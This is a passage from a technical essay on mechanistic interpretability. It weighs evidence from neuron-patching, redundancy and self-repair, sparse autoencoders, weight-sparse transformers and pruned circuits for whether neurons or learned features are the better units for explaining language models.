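Yavuz describes a demonstration in Cammarata's essay that raises this question. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Goodfire's researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of a model contributed to an answer, to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When they removed the group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

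The comparison with random neurons shows that the group matters. But Yavuz points out that the essay doesn't report how the researchers chose the group's size, how they removed the neurons, or what happens when only some are missing. Removing ten of the 18, or ten other neurons, might have been enough.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three smaller models. His study is a single-author preprint with at most 11 questions per model, and he didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

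Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba (the *bridge*) and the second to Scar. The models got nearly all the individual facts right but combined them correctly on only about half of the questions. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge. For each model, Yavuz kept the questions it answered correctly with the right answer's logit at least 1 above the bridge's.

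For each question, he chose 12 neurons, half by their measured effect and half by attribution score. He then replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every subset. In the table, an answer has flipped if the model comes to prefer the bridge to the right answer.

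| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Changing the model's answer rarely required patching the full group of neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma, and the effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons.

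Flipped questions more often had subsets with no neuron in common when the model was less confident. Such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz treats this as exploratory because he chose the cutoff after seeing the results for Qwen.

Some such link would appear even if the neurons had nothing special in common. Suppose that patching any of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5, and that these effects add up. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so the 12 contain two separate flipping groups. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, so there cannot be two separate groups. Whether a flipping subset is unique therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer, even when the neurons and their effects stay the same.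 The real effects overlapped somewhat, since patching a subset typically had about a fifth less effect than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

Yavuz's separate flipping subsets are alternative ways to change an answer. If overwriting either subset ruins the answer, the model needs both intact to produce it, so the subsets are not substitutes for each other and should not be called redundant.

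Patching typically raised the logit of the bridge, "Simba", by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer, "Scar", by 3.7, so it did more than remove information. Some of this effect was general disruption. When Yavuz instead inserted activations from an unrelated two-step question, the logit difference still fell by 85 to 92 percent of its original value, about half as much as with the matching first-step question.

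Each group of neurons was specific to its own question. When that question was rephrased, the subsets with the largest effects were nearly the same. On other two-step questions, with patches taken from those questions' own first steps, the same neurons lowered the logit difference by only 9 to 18 percent, compared with 152 to 189 percent on the question they were chosen for. The neurons seem to be involved with particular facts rather than with two-step reasoning in general.

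### Six votes for a vowel

To test whether different neurons can produce the same behaviour, an experimenter has to keep some subsets and remove the rest. Shilov and colleagues did this with the six neurons that make Llama choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They used 100 prompts on which these neurons had passed their tests. In the six layers containing the neurons, they set every other MLP neuron to zero, except the "always on" ones, and tried all 64 subsets of the six. The table names each neuron by its layer.

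| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the effect alone, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

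These neurons are redundant, because the pair in layers 5 and 14 preserves the prediction almost perfectly and the other four preserve most of it without the pair. A search for the smallest set that keeps the behaviour would return the pair and miss the other four. Measuring completeness would reveal the omission, because much of the behaviour would remain after the pair was removed.

Other groups depend heavily on one member. In the community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The MLP neurons outside the community in those layers were already set to zero, except for the "always on" ones. The other six members therefore can't replace this neuron, but neurons outside the community might partly replace it in the intact model.

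### Repair after an ablation

Parts of a model can also become more active when another part fails. The best-known evidence comes from whole layers. *The Hydra Effect* describes Google DeepMind experiments that tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, the researchers compared two measures of importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond.

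On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. But when the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 increased its contribution. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs had lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

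In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

If a backup takes over after a layer is ablated, the small total effect understates what the layer contributed in the normal run. But if a later MLP normally cancels part of what the layer writes, that part never reaches the output, so the total effect is the fairer measure of the layer's net contribution.

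Cancellation seems to be common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers tended to write to the residual stream in partly opposite directions in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed how strongly a layer wrote, the next layer adjusted its correction. An ablation may therefore remove both a contribution and the correction it would have triggered.

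Some apparent repair doesn't involve any other component taking over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary training text. They traced part of the repair, possibly 30 percent, to the normalisation that the model applies just before it computes the logits. Let $\ell$ be the right token's logit, $D$ the head's direct effect on it, and $S$ and $S'$ the numbers by which the normalisation divides before and after the ablation. If the head's replacement output has no direct effect and nothing else in the model responds, the logit changes by

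$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

Removing a head usually makes the residual vector smaller, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the remaining contributions are amplified. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, a drop nearly 40 percent smaller than the head's contribution. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron, although removing one neuron usually changes the size of the vector much less.

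Rushing and Nanda also found that repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens the model overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Multiplying ablation effects by a constant therefore can't undo the bias.

They found that small sets of MLP neurons do much of the cancelling, and that the neurons involved differ between prompts. Such neurons could be a problem for the neuron view because, as *The Hydra Effect* warns, they may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, since they respond to the model's own intermediate computations. A researcher who reads the texts that activate such a neuron might see no pattern, even though the neuron's function is easy to state once the researcher knows what it cancels.

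None of these experiments tested whether neurons compensate for the loss of others. If several of the six neurons for "an" already push towards a vowel in the normal run, the model can tolerate losing one even if the others don't change. With or without compensation, ablating neurons one at a time can make every member of an important group look dispensable.

### Several perfect circuits for one task

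Alternatives are easiest to study in networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself. There were many, and the neurons in each had several consistent interpretations as logic gates. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. For instance, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms they tried passed the intervention tests perfectly, each at several locations in the network.

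These explanations conflict because they give different accounts of how the same network computes the same function. But XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has to fit only four cases. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, any of which could rule an explanation out, but it also has far more subsets of neurons in which to find one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found alternative sets in GPT-2 for the task of identifying which of two people receives an object. They studied connections between attention heads and MLPs, not neurons. They used an optimiser to search for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

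Both sets identified the right person every time. Of about 32,500 connections, the first set had 1,158 and the second had 1,289, and they shared only 96. This overlap is very small, but it is about double the 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share. Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. They also found a set of just three connections that could do the task, and when they excluded any one of the three, the search still found good alternatives.

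Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid circuits for the task. They distinguish this from the Hydra effect, arguing that the alternatives coexist in the model before any damage.

One of their own measurements makes this less certain. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2 percent (guessing gives 50), even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or the second set works only when the connections outside it are off. In the second case, the optimisation produced a way to do the task with GPT-2's parts that the intact model may not use. Reaching a given score may also not be enough to identify a mechanism when three connections can reach it.

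### What redundancy counts against

Redundancy may seem to count against treating a single neuron as the unit, but not against treating the group as the unit. The tests of the "an" community support this if a unit is something the behaviour can't do without, because the behaviour needs the group as a whole but doesn't need any one neuron in it.

But a neuron can be meaningful even if others can replace it. If a room has two smoke detectors, the alarm will still go off after one is removed, but each of them detects smoke. Redundancy can even make individual neurons easier to interpret. The layer-14 neuron alone reduces the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, so the description of the group's function nearly fits that neuron. Each of Llama's addition neurons contributes a smaller part of the group's function, so a description like "the sum, modulo 5" fits the group better than it fits any single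 neuron. This argument applies only within the task, because neurons that can replace each other after "an" may do quite different things elsewhere.

Redundancy inside the group doesn't undermine the claim about the group, but substitutes outside it could. Removing the group from the otherwise intact model tests for them, because the behaviour would survive if another set of neurons could already do the job. Removing the six "an" neurons changed most predictions drastically, so the rest of the model had no adequate replacement ready. The agreement circuit passed a similar test.

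This test doesn't exclude a set like Chen and colleagues' second one, which might work only when most of the model is switched off. This limitation matters less for explaining what the model normally does than for claims based only on experiments that keep a set and delete everything else. Such experiments can succeed with sets that the intact model doesn't use in the same way.

Even a group that passes the test may not have exact boundaries. The "an" community would work about as well with five members, and in Yavuz's experiment the number of neurons needed to flip an answer depended on the model's confidence. Shilov and colleagues' algorithm produces larger or smaller groups depending on its settings. So "about six neurons, mostly interchangeable" describes the finding better than a list of six that implies each is essential.

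In Goodfire's demonstration, removing the 18 neurons provided good evidence that the answer "Scar" depended on something in the group. That would still be true if removing only four of them, or 18 others, had the same effect. But such a result would count much more against the claim that these 18 neurons are *the* mechanism for the answer. That claim requires showing that the group leaves out nothing important and includes little that is irrelevant.

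How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard that requires an explanation only to predict the model's behaviour or let people control it, and several explanations can meet that standard. But one successful intervention may not be enough for control. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour permanently by deleting neurons needs to know whether the model could still produce it using other neurons, perhaps after further training.

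Méloux and colleagues found that a single algorithm could match several different subspaces of a network's activations. Replacing neurons with other directions therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, so the non-uniqueness of neuron sets isn't a reason to prefer learned features.

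## Whether learned features or sparsely trained neurons make better units

If neurons are imperfect units, the two main alternatives are to train an SAE or a transcoder to find better units in the existing model, and to train a new model whose neurons are easier to read. Both approaches have produced explanations that look clean, but both have faults that are easy to miss.

### What goes wrong with learned features

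An explanation built from SAE features also leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Variance scales with the square of length, so an SAE that misses only 10 percent of the variance still makes errors about 32 percent as long as the activations' typical deviation from their mean. The behaviour under study may depend on what the SAE misses, as the agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues did in the residual stream.

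The units also depend on the size of the dictionary. When an SAE has more entries, a single feature often becomes several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 entries. With 4,096 entries they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. Neither dictionary is wrong, but they give different counts of the model's features.

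*Feature absorption* is harder to notice because the faulty feature looks interpretable. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "snake" as perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$, so its activation on the word "snake" is $p + c$. An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly in two ways.

| Units active on "snake" | Strengths | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| One for $p$ and one for $c$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
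| One for the combined direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

Training penalises total strength, so it favours the combined direction. The unit for S then fires on "sand" and "seven" but not on "snake". Someone who read the texts that activate it would see only words beginning with S and would miss the exception. Ablating the unit would also leave the model's information about the first letter of "snake" untouched. The "four-digit years" neuron that didn't fire on 2003 had a similar gap, but here the SAE's training creates the gap, and the model itself may represent the letter consistently.

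The text used to train an SAE also matters, because a property has to occur in it often enough for the SAE to learn a unit for that property. A property that occurs once in ten million tokens will appear about ten times in 100 million tokens, and about 800 times in the eight billion that Bricken and colleagues used. An SAE trained on the smaller sample may have no unit for it, even if the model represents it clearly.

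Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should measure this routinely. Their score pairs up features from two training runs and averages the similarity of the pairs. The best-suited designs reached 0.80 on language-model activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Neurons don't have this problem, because two researchers who study the same model study the same neurons, whatever those neurons mean.

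Transcoders can also misdescribe the steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical operations with a known circuit. Transcoders that span several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. For the question about Dallas, this fault would produce an explanation that goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues did find the intermediate step, Texas, so the fault is more worrying when a transcoder shows none.

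### Clean features from untrained networks

People often judge SAEs by automatic scores, such as how well short descriptions predict when the learned features fire. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions kept the trained word embeddings, some had random embeddings too, and some used the weights Pythia had before training. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent identity.

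A language model described 100 features sampled from each SAE, then judged which highlighted tokens in a set of passages had actually activated each feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. The SAEs' accuracy in reconstructing activations also didn't reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones.

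Heap and colleagues found one measure that did distinguish trained models from random ones, the entropy of each feature's activity across different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The SAEs trained on the random models mostly found features for one or a few tokens, such as a feature that fires on "Tuesday". Such features are easy to describe accurately, but a network can produce them without learning anything.

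A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the input $x = Dz$ mixes a few active sources $z$ along the directions in $D$. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which contains the same sources along new directions. An SAE may therefore recover structure that was already in the text. Random nonlinear layers might even make the activations sparser, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations in toy models.

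They conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related problem. When a probe could use five units to detect a property, SAEs with part of their own network left at random values came within 3 to 8 percent of fully trained ones.

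These results weaken the case for learned features but don't eliminate it. Heap and colleagues note that automatic scores did distinguish trained weights from random ones in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings also compared neurons and features from the same trained model. But some of the learned features' advantage could come from units that detect single tokens, which raters can easily describe.

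Neuron descriptions need the same random-network baseline. There is less reason to expect clean neurons there, since each neuron would combine many tokens with arbitrary weights. If a trained model's neurons are much cleaner, the difference must come from training, because there is no auxiliary network that could have produced it.

### What people recognise in images

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements instead of automatic scores to compare neurons with units from dictionary methods in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The judgements came from three online experiments with 481 participants. A unit counted as interpretable if people could recognise a common visual pattern in the images that activated it most and pick out the same pattern in new images. The dictionary units were consistently more interpretable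 than the neurons, and their advantage grew in deeper layers.

ResNet50 also seemed more interpretable than VGG16, but only when Colin and colleagues compared dictionary units. They suggest that ResNet50 spreads its representations over more neurons, so comparing only neurons hides the difference. How interpretable a network's neurons are therefore seems to depend on its architecture, and we can't assume that Llama's neurons resemble those of either classifier.

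The result could differ in either direction for language models. They have to represent many more kinds of things, so more of those things should have to share each neuron. But each of Llama's MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, while no convolutional layer in the two classifiers has more than 2,048 channels. Patterns may also be harder to recognise in text. People can see at a glance that several pictures contain stripes, but they may need to know that *podem* is a plural verb to see what a text neuron represents. The test also judges units by their strongest examples, which has the usual limits.

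### Neurons and features on the same causal test

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of causal roles. Half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. The other half tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that holds a particular variable, such as the digit carried in a sum.

For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 has to carry a 1, because 7 + 5 is more than 9. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a set of units holds the carried digit, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce exactly the predicted answer. In another task, which uses facts about cities, replacing the units for a city's continent should change the model's answer about its continent but not its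 answers about country and language, so the test measures specificity as well as influence.

Mueller and colleagues trained masks over single coordinates and, separately, over SAE features to select the units whose swaps best match the predictions. They compared both kinds of unit with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions for each variable, and with replacing the whole vector. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, which Arora and colleagues also used.

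| Variable | DAS directions | Single coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| The answer itself in the same quiz | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Carried digit | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

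SAE features did worse than single coordinates in every row. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons as units for locating known variables. They also conclude that directions not aligned with the coordinates are generally better than either, since DAS did best overall.

The "neurons" in these tests are coordinates of any internal vector, and most of the tests used the residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the result only weakly supports MLP neurons as units, though it is evidence that SAE features aren't automatically better. A mask can also choose many coordinates that together isolate a variable, even if no single one has a clear meaning.

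That may explain why Marks and colleagues found such a large advantage for learned features when they removed gender from a classifier. They allowed only 55 units of each kind, whereas a mask can select as many coordinates as a concept is spread over. The two studies also use different models and tasks, so this is only a hypothesis.

DAS can confirm a hypothesis, but it can't replace neurons or SAEs in general because researchers have to tell it which variable to find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the benchmark, methods that use nonlinear functions to locate variables brought substantial improvements. Some variables may therefore not correspond to directions, but a flexible enough function might also compute the variable itself instead of finding where the model stores it.

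### Training neurons to have few connections

One can also train a model whose neurons are less likely to be mixtures, instead of finding better units in an existing model. Only a few units of an SAE are active at once, but each may still interact with many others. *Weight sparsity* limits the connections directly by forcing most weights to be zero. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, its main advantage is that the interactions are certain to be sparse. This could solve a problem that remained in Llama, where the agreement circuit had too many connections to read.

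In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to write Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged spreading a concept over many coordinates.

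They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for each task, they trained a mask to select as few nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task low. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one residual coordinate. They fixed every unselected node at its average value on the training text.

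When a sparse model and an ordinary dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections. Deleting a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged the model's performance.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark.
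2. They write to two residual coordinates. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second.
4. The copied value makes the model choose the matching mark.

The components in this circuit have 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit. That is few enough that one could list everything the components do in the model, which would be hopeless for a typical neuron in Llama. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full training text and found that some, but not all, had exactly one meaning there too.

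A circuit for lists provided a harder test. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. The circuit estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the signal until the model closed it with only one. Both predictions were right. The second error occurred in the complete model as well as in the circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability.

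According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered among the weights save little time. Among models of the same total size, those with more zeros had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

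Their method also didn't fully separate concepts. Some were still spread over several nodes that had other functions too, particularly on harder tasks, though much less than in dense models.

Making an existing model sparse doesn't seem to have the same effect as training it to be sparse. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained vision transformers and found that the circuits usually got larger. The models had learned their computations with all their weights available, and deleting weights afterwards apparently didn't simplify those computations.

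Gao and colleagues tried another way to apply their method to existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed one coordinate of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from four-layer models, but they suggest that a readable sparse model could help explain a dense one.

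### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that performs well may not work the way the model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, jacob_drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But four experiments suggested that the circuits didn't describe what the models were doing.

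The simplest test used a nonsense task. After a sentence like "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The normal task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense rule was useless to the model, so pruning must have produced the circuit. But there were only ten names, and the model already had to represent their gender to predict pronouns, so pruning only needed to find nodes that happened to connect gender to the two words.

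A circuit for the normal pronoun task doesn't show how the complete model finds the name, which is an important step. In the complete model, an attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. This still works because the head can copy values only from nodes that are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere.

Some nodes changed meaning when jacob_drori pruned other nodes from the model. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the complete one. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the complete model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't distinguish the two. A researcher who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have given each a clear label that was wrong for the complete model.

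The remaining experiment tested pruned circuits on prompts unlike those used for pruning. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. One of the models was right on 89 percent of these sentences and on 81 percent of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. When jacob_drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, 77 of the circuits did well on the original sentences, but many of those 77 failed almost completely when the names had the same gender, because they had used the shortcut.

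The final normalisation is part of the explanation, because it amplifies what is left after an ablation. A pruned model can therefore choose the right word with only a few of the nodes that push towards it. When jacob_drori fixed the scaling at its values in the complete model, circuits had to be much larger to perform as well. They generalised better to the new sentences in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scaling didn't solve the problem.

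The critique has limits. jacob_drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would have given circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The experiments are also evidence against the pruning method, not sparse training. It has not yet been tested whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a more faithful method.

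A commenter on the post found the changes in the nodes' behaviour convincing but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally seen the opposite. Another reported similar problems in other work and suspected, without having checked, that they might also affect recent research on neurons. In a large network, a search can choose which nodes to delete so that their effects cancel. To prevent this, this second commenter proposed an *adversarial* test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimiser then chooses which of the others to delete to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. A circuit that works only because of a lucky combination of deletions should fail. The optimiser needs restrictions, such as making one choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

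Neuron circuits are less exposed to this problem when researchers choose them by ranking. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron and took the highest, whereas training a mask can search many combinations and keep whichever happens to work. But they replaced all the other MLP neurons with averages, which changes the inputs to the neurons they kept. The score alone doesn't show whether those neurons still respond as they do in the complete model, but comparing their activations before and after the replacement would.

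Deleting the circuit from the complete model isn't a sufficient check either, because a node can be necessary in the complete model but have a different function there. The bracket experiment is better evidence because Gao and colleagues used their explanation to predict mistakes that the complete model then made. A circuit that chose the opposite of the second name's gender would have failed such a test on any sentence with two girls.

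## How to weigh a neuron-patching result

A successful intervention on a few neurons can support at least five claims, from "these neurons affect the score" to "this is what they mean", and each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: the set affects the task | Overwrite the set, then random sets of the same size from the same layers | The score changes no more than with random sets |
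| Sufficiency: the set is enough for the task | Keep the set and hold all other neurons at their averages | Most of the score disappears |
| Content: the set carries information that the answer depends on | Copy in the set's values from a prompt with a different right answer, then from one with the same right answer | The answer doesn't follow the copied values |
| Reuse: the set plays the same role on new inputs | Repeat the copying on new wordings and ordinary text | The effect vanishes or becomes a different effect |
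| Meaning: one statement describes the group, or each neuron in it | Write the statement first, then predict activations and effects on unrelated text | The neurons fire on text that the statement excludes, or overwriting them changes unrelated behaviour |

A comparison with random sets can make a neuron set look sufficient when it is only influential. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written text from BERT's internal sentence vectors. They selected between 53 and 92 coordinates and copied their values from the vectors of AI-written texts into those of human-written texts. This flipped the classifier's verdict 10 to 16 times as often as copying random coordinates did, and they conclude that the selected coordinates are sufficient to drive its AI predictions. But the copying flipped only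 1 to 8 percent of the texts, and the ratio is large because random coordinates flipped almost none. Setting the selected coordinates to their averages left the classifier's accuracy largely intact. These results show that the coordinates influence the classifier, but not that they are sufficient in the sense of the table. They also give little evidence of how BERT itself uses the coordinates, since the edit changed only the stored values that the classifier reads.

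The Pythia-1B study of subject-verb agreement has a good test of content. On sentences like "The key to the cabinet", the right verb's log-probability exceeded the wrong verb's by 3.48 on average. Changing "key" to "keys" moved this gap to −3.48. When the researchers left the sentence alone and copied in only the circuit's values (18 neurons and one attention head) from the "keys" version, the gap moved to −2.29. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* therefore gives the circuit a score of

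$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 0.83$$

The study calls this "sufficiency", but it is closer to "content" in the table, because the rest of the model kept running normally. A signal that is the same in both sentences couldn't produce this effect.

A content test can reveal information that the model fails to use. Llama often gets questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activations that should hold the sum into an ordinary addition prompt. In 63 percent of these interventions, the model produced the right sum (30 in this example), so it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

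To test whether neurons are reused on new inputs, it's important to repeat the copying and not just the ablation. Zeroing the 12 capital-question neurons hurt performance on new questions almost as much as on the original ones, but only because the neurons' activations were nearly constant. The evidence of reuse is stronger for the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, where copying the values moved the gap by 78 to 89 percent of the full amount on three other templates and by 82 percent on 80 Wikipedia sentences. Copying failed on templates with an added adverb, a limit that the original template alone wouldn't have revealed.

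A claim about what a neuron or learned feature means needs tests of both what activates it and what effects it has. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that learned features often seem alike in the text that activates them and the tokens they promote, yet affect the model's behaviour differently.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a result should change our minds depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose we have a small set of neurons and two hypotheses: the neurons are *units*, each with one meaning, or they are *mixtures*. Bayes' rule says

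$$\frac{P(\text{units}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{mixtures}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{units})}{P(\text{mixtures})} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{units})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{mixtures})}$$

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose we start at even odds that the neurons are interpretable units rather than mixtures of features. A small set would carry most of the effect with probability 0.9 if the neurons are units and 0.6 if they are mixtures. The second number is high because a mixed neuron can carry a task perfectly when its other features never occur in the prompts. Finding that the set carries most of the effect multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the probability that the neurons are units rises from 0.50 to only 0.60.

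Now suppose we test specificity by checking that overwriting the neurons doesn't change behaviour unrelated to the task. Units pass this test with probability 0.8 and mixtures with probability 0.1.

| Evidence | Odds of units to mixtures | Probability of units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| The set carries most of the effect | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| It also passes the specificity test | 12 | 0.92 |
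| It fails the specificity test instead | 0.33 | 0.25 |

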